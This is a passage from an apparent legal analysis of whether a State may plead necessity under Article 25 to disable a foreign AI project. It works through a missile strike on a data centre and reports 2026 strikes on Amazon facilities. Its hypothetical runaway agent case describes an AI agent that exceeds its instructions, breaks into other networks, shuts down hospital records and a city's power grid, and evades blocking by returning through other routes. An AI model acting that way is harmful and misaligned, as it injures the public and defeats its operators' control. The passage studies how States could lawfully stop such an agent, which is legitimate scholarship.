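In this version of the case, A has the evidence it lacked. B's documents set a date in May 2027 for using the finished system against A's nuclear forces, and several of B's scientists have confirmed the danger. A offers to halt its own project, and B refuses. A gives public warning, waits ten days and then, at night, fires missiles at the data centre where the company is training the model. Three guards die, and the fire destroys the records of several hospitals in B.

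The peril is now as well established as a government could hope for, and A acted openly, but the plea still fails the first test, which is whether A may make it at all. A's strongest argument is that one strike on one building, at night and after a warning, is too slight to be aggression, so it breaches only the ordinary ban on force. But the General Assembly counts bombardment as aggression, the Charter probably excludes the plea for lesser force too, and no court has accepted the plea for aggression or lesser force. The Security Council's condemnation of the raid on Osirak, another facility that had not yet started operating, also counts against A.

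If A's evidence is this good, A would do better to argue self-defence against an imminent attack. That is a separate claim with its own tests, and it would rest on B's plan to attack rather than on the technology.

Governments have already bombed data centres during a war. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran also fired drones and missiles at neighbouring States. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March. A third Amazon centre, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, perhaps by a drone that landed nearby. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery services. Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* reports that US and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

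Iran did not plead necessity. Its state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the centres to identify their role in supporting the enemy's "military and intelligence activities". That claim relies on the law of war, which allows an army to attack an object that contributes effectively to military action if destroying it brings a definite military advantage. Moffet and Travers find no public evidence that the centres served the US military, and think the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes. They have too little information to say the same of the strikes on Tehran. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) also concludes that the public record does not establish that the attacks on Amazon's centres were lawful.

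According to Just Security's discussion of Iran, an attacker must find out whether a building is a military target before striking it, and may not strike in order to find out. The same reasoning applies to a plea of necessity, so a State that disables an AI project to learn how dangerous it was has admitted that it had not established the peril.

None of this affects whether a State may attack another country in the first place, which Just Security expressly leaves aside. Choosing a purely military site would not help A either. The Intercept (2026) reports that Microsoft reserves some cloud regions for the Pentagon. Separate sites like these make it easier to spare civilians, but in peacetime the ban on force protects military sites as much as civilian ones.

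If a court nevertheless agreed to hear the plea, A's independence would count as an essential interest, and the documents would satisfy the test of peril. A would then have to explain why it needed missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a powerful State could cut off a rival's supply of advanced AI hardware for months or even years. If A or its allies make parts that the data centre needs, they could usually refuse to sell them without breaking any obligation. Refusing to sell would not stop a run due to finish within weeks, but a court would ask why A had kept selling until then.

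If A could have stopped the training with a less violent remote operation, the missile strike also went beyond what was strictly necessary, even though the remote operation would itself have needed an excuse. A might reply that a company can recover from a cyber operation in weeks, while a data centre takes years to replace. That reply is reasonable if no other data centre can do the work, but Wildeford and Delaney doubt this because a developer could move the training elsewhere.

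The harm to others would probably defeat the plea on its own. Three people died, and hospitals lost their records. Damage from an attack on a data centre is hard to limit because one building serves many unrelated customers. Moffet and Travers note that a 2021 fire at a commercial data centre in Strasbourg took more than 3.6 million web pages offline. On the comparative reading of Article 25, A could answer that three deaths and some lost records weigh less than its survival as a State. The literal reading leaves no room for that answer, because it does not weigh the two interests against each other.

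Whether A had contributed to the danger would matter less here than in the case of the spoiled training run, because B's plan to disarm A was B's own choice. Compensation would matter more. A could not undo the destruction of the building or the deaths of the guards, and other governments would look first for an offer to pay, even if the customary plea left open whether A owed compensation.

Only a legal basis other than necessity could change the result. B might consent to the strike, or the Security Council might authorise it. A treaty containing something like Article XII might also allow it between the parties, much as the 1969 convention allowed coastal States to deal with leaking tankers, but a treaty cannot override the ban on aggression.

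### A runaway AI agent

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. A company in State B builds one to look for security weaknesses in its customers' networks. One night the agent goes beyond its instructions and starts breaking into other networks from rented servers in B. By 2 a.m. it has shut down the record systems of eleven hospitals in State A and cut the power to a city. A's engineers block its traffic, but it comes back by other routes. Neither the company nor the firm that rents out the servers answers the phone. The duty officer at B's cyber agency says that nobody there can order a shutdown before 9 a.m. At 3.30 a.m. A's cyber agency enters the servers and stops the agent. It copies the activity logs, leaves everything else on the servers intact, and tells B what it has done within the hour.

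This is the situation the plea fits best. B's company made a mistake, but B itself may not have breached any obligation, so A might have no right to take countermeasures. Stopping a program without damaging the machine is unlikely to count as force, and at least eight governments accept that a State can plead necessity in cyberspace. Hospitals and electricity are essential interests by any definition.

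The danger is no longer a forecast, because eleven hospitals are without records and A has a log of the next networks the agent was trying to enter. RAND (2026) expects that disruptive and damaging AI incidents "may become a persistent feature" as companies and governments connect autonomous agents to more systems. That general warning would not establish a peril, just as the allied agencies' statement would not in the case of the training run, but A does not need it.

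The log matters more to the plea than the hospitals do, because damage that has already happened is not a peril. Stopping the agent at 3.30 did not restore what it had shut down at 1.00, so A must show that more damage was coming. If the agent had stopped by itself at 3.00, entering the servers would have been an investigation, and the plea would fail. The plea would also fail if A had found an idle copy of the agent on its networks, with no sign of what would set it off.

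On the only-way test, A can show that it tried each obvious alternative. B might say that the hospitals could have disconnected from the internet until morning. If doctors could have worked from paper for five hours, disconnecting was a lawful alternative, even if it was expensive and unpleasant. If the hospitals needed the network to run intensive care, disconnecting would not have protected the interest. The power cut makes A's argument easier, because a grid operator may be unable to switch to paper.

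The plea therefore depends mostly on A's records from a few hours, which need to show whom it called, when, and what they said. If the firm that rented out the servers had an emergency line that A never tried, a court could reject the plea without considering the damage. A standing arrangement between governments for shutting down dangerous agents would make the plea even harder to establish, since a State that bypassed it would have failed to use the procedure meant for its problem. A and B could sensibly create one in their official talks.

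A's plea also covers only stopping the agent, because the emergency was a running program and ended when the program stopped. Once inside the company's servers, A's agency might be tempted to copy the underlying model, read the research plans or delete the model so that nobody could use it again. Deleting the model, even as a precaution, would be sabotage of an AI project, and A would have to establish a separate peril to justify it.

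The harm to others looks small, though A should have checked what else ran on the rented servers. If stopping the agent had also stopped an ambulance service in B, a literal reading of Article 25 might bar the plea even though more people in A were at risk. Outdated hospital software would count as at most a peripheral contribution by A to the emergency. A's contribution would be more than peripheral if one of its own ministries had hired the company to test its networks and had waived the limits on where the agent could go.

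Afterwards A must leave the servers, give B the logs and tell the company how A got in. A would be wise to offer to pay for any damage to other customers, although nothing clearly obliges it to. B benefits from the sabotage, because the company's agent might have gone on to attack hospitals in B.

This case comes closest to the acts that other States let pass, especially the bombing of the Torrey Canyon. In both, the danger was visible, the foreign owner lost little of value, and the act also removed a threat to others. A would be in a better position than Britain was in 1967, because A gave a legal reason and Britain did not. The case also resembles Argentina's successful plea in LG&E in that the emergency had already begun when the government acted.

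A should still not expect to win easily in court, where most pleas of necessity have failed. But B has little reason to sue over a program that its own company wanted to stop. If B publicly accepted A's explanation, that would set a stronger precedent than the lack of protest in 1967.

### Results

| Test | Spoiled training run | Missile strike on a data centre | Runaway AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
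| Is the plea open? | Yes | No, because A used armed force | Yes |
| Essential interest | Passes: A's independence | Would pass | Passes: hospitals and electricity |
| Grave and imminent peril | Fails: experts disagree on every step | Would pass on B's own documents | Passes if the logs show more attacks coming |
| Only way | Fails: A never put its demands to B | Doubtful: supply restrictions or a remote operation | Passes if A tried the owner, the host and B |
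| Serious harm to others | Probably passes | Probably fails: deaths and lost hospital records | Passes if nothing vital shared the servers |
| Contribution | Doubtful: A runs its own project | Probably passes | Passes |
| Afterwards | A must reveal and end the interference | A cannot undo the harm | A leaves the servers and hands over the logs |
| Proof | Very hard while A denies the act | Good: A acted openly | Good: A kept records and told B |
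| Likely result | Fails | Fails, whatever the evidence | Probably succeeds, or B lets it pass |
| Closest precedent | Hungary's dams, 1997 | Osirak, 1981 | Torrey Canyon, 1967 |
| What would change the result | Independent proof, a refused offer of inspection and a halt to A's own project | Only another legal basis, such as B's consent or Security Council authorisation | An official in B who could have acted in time, or A deleting the model as well |
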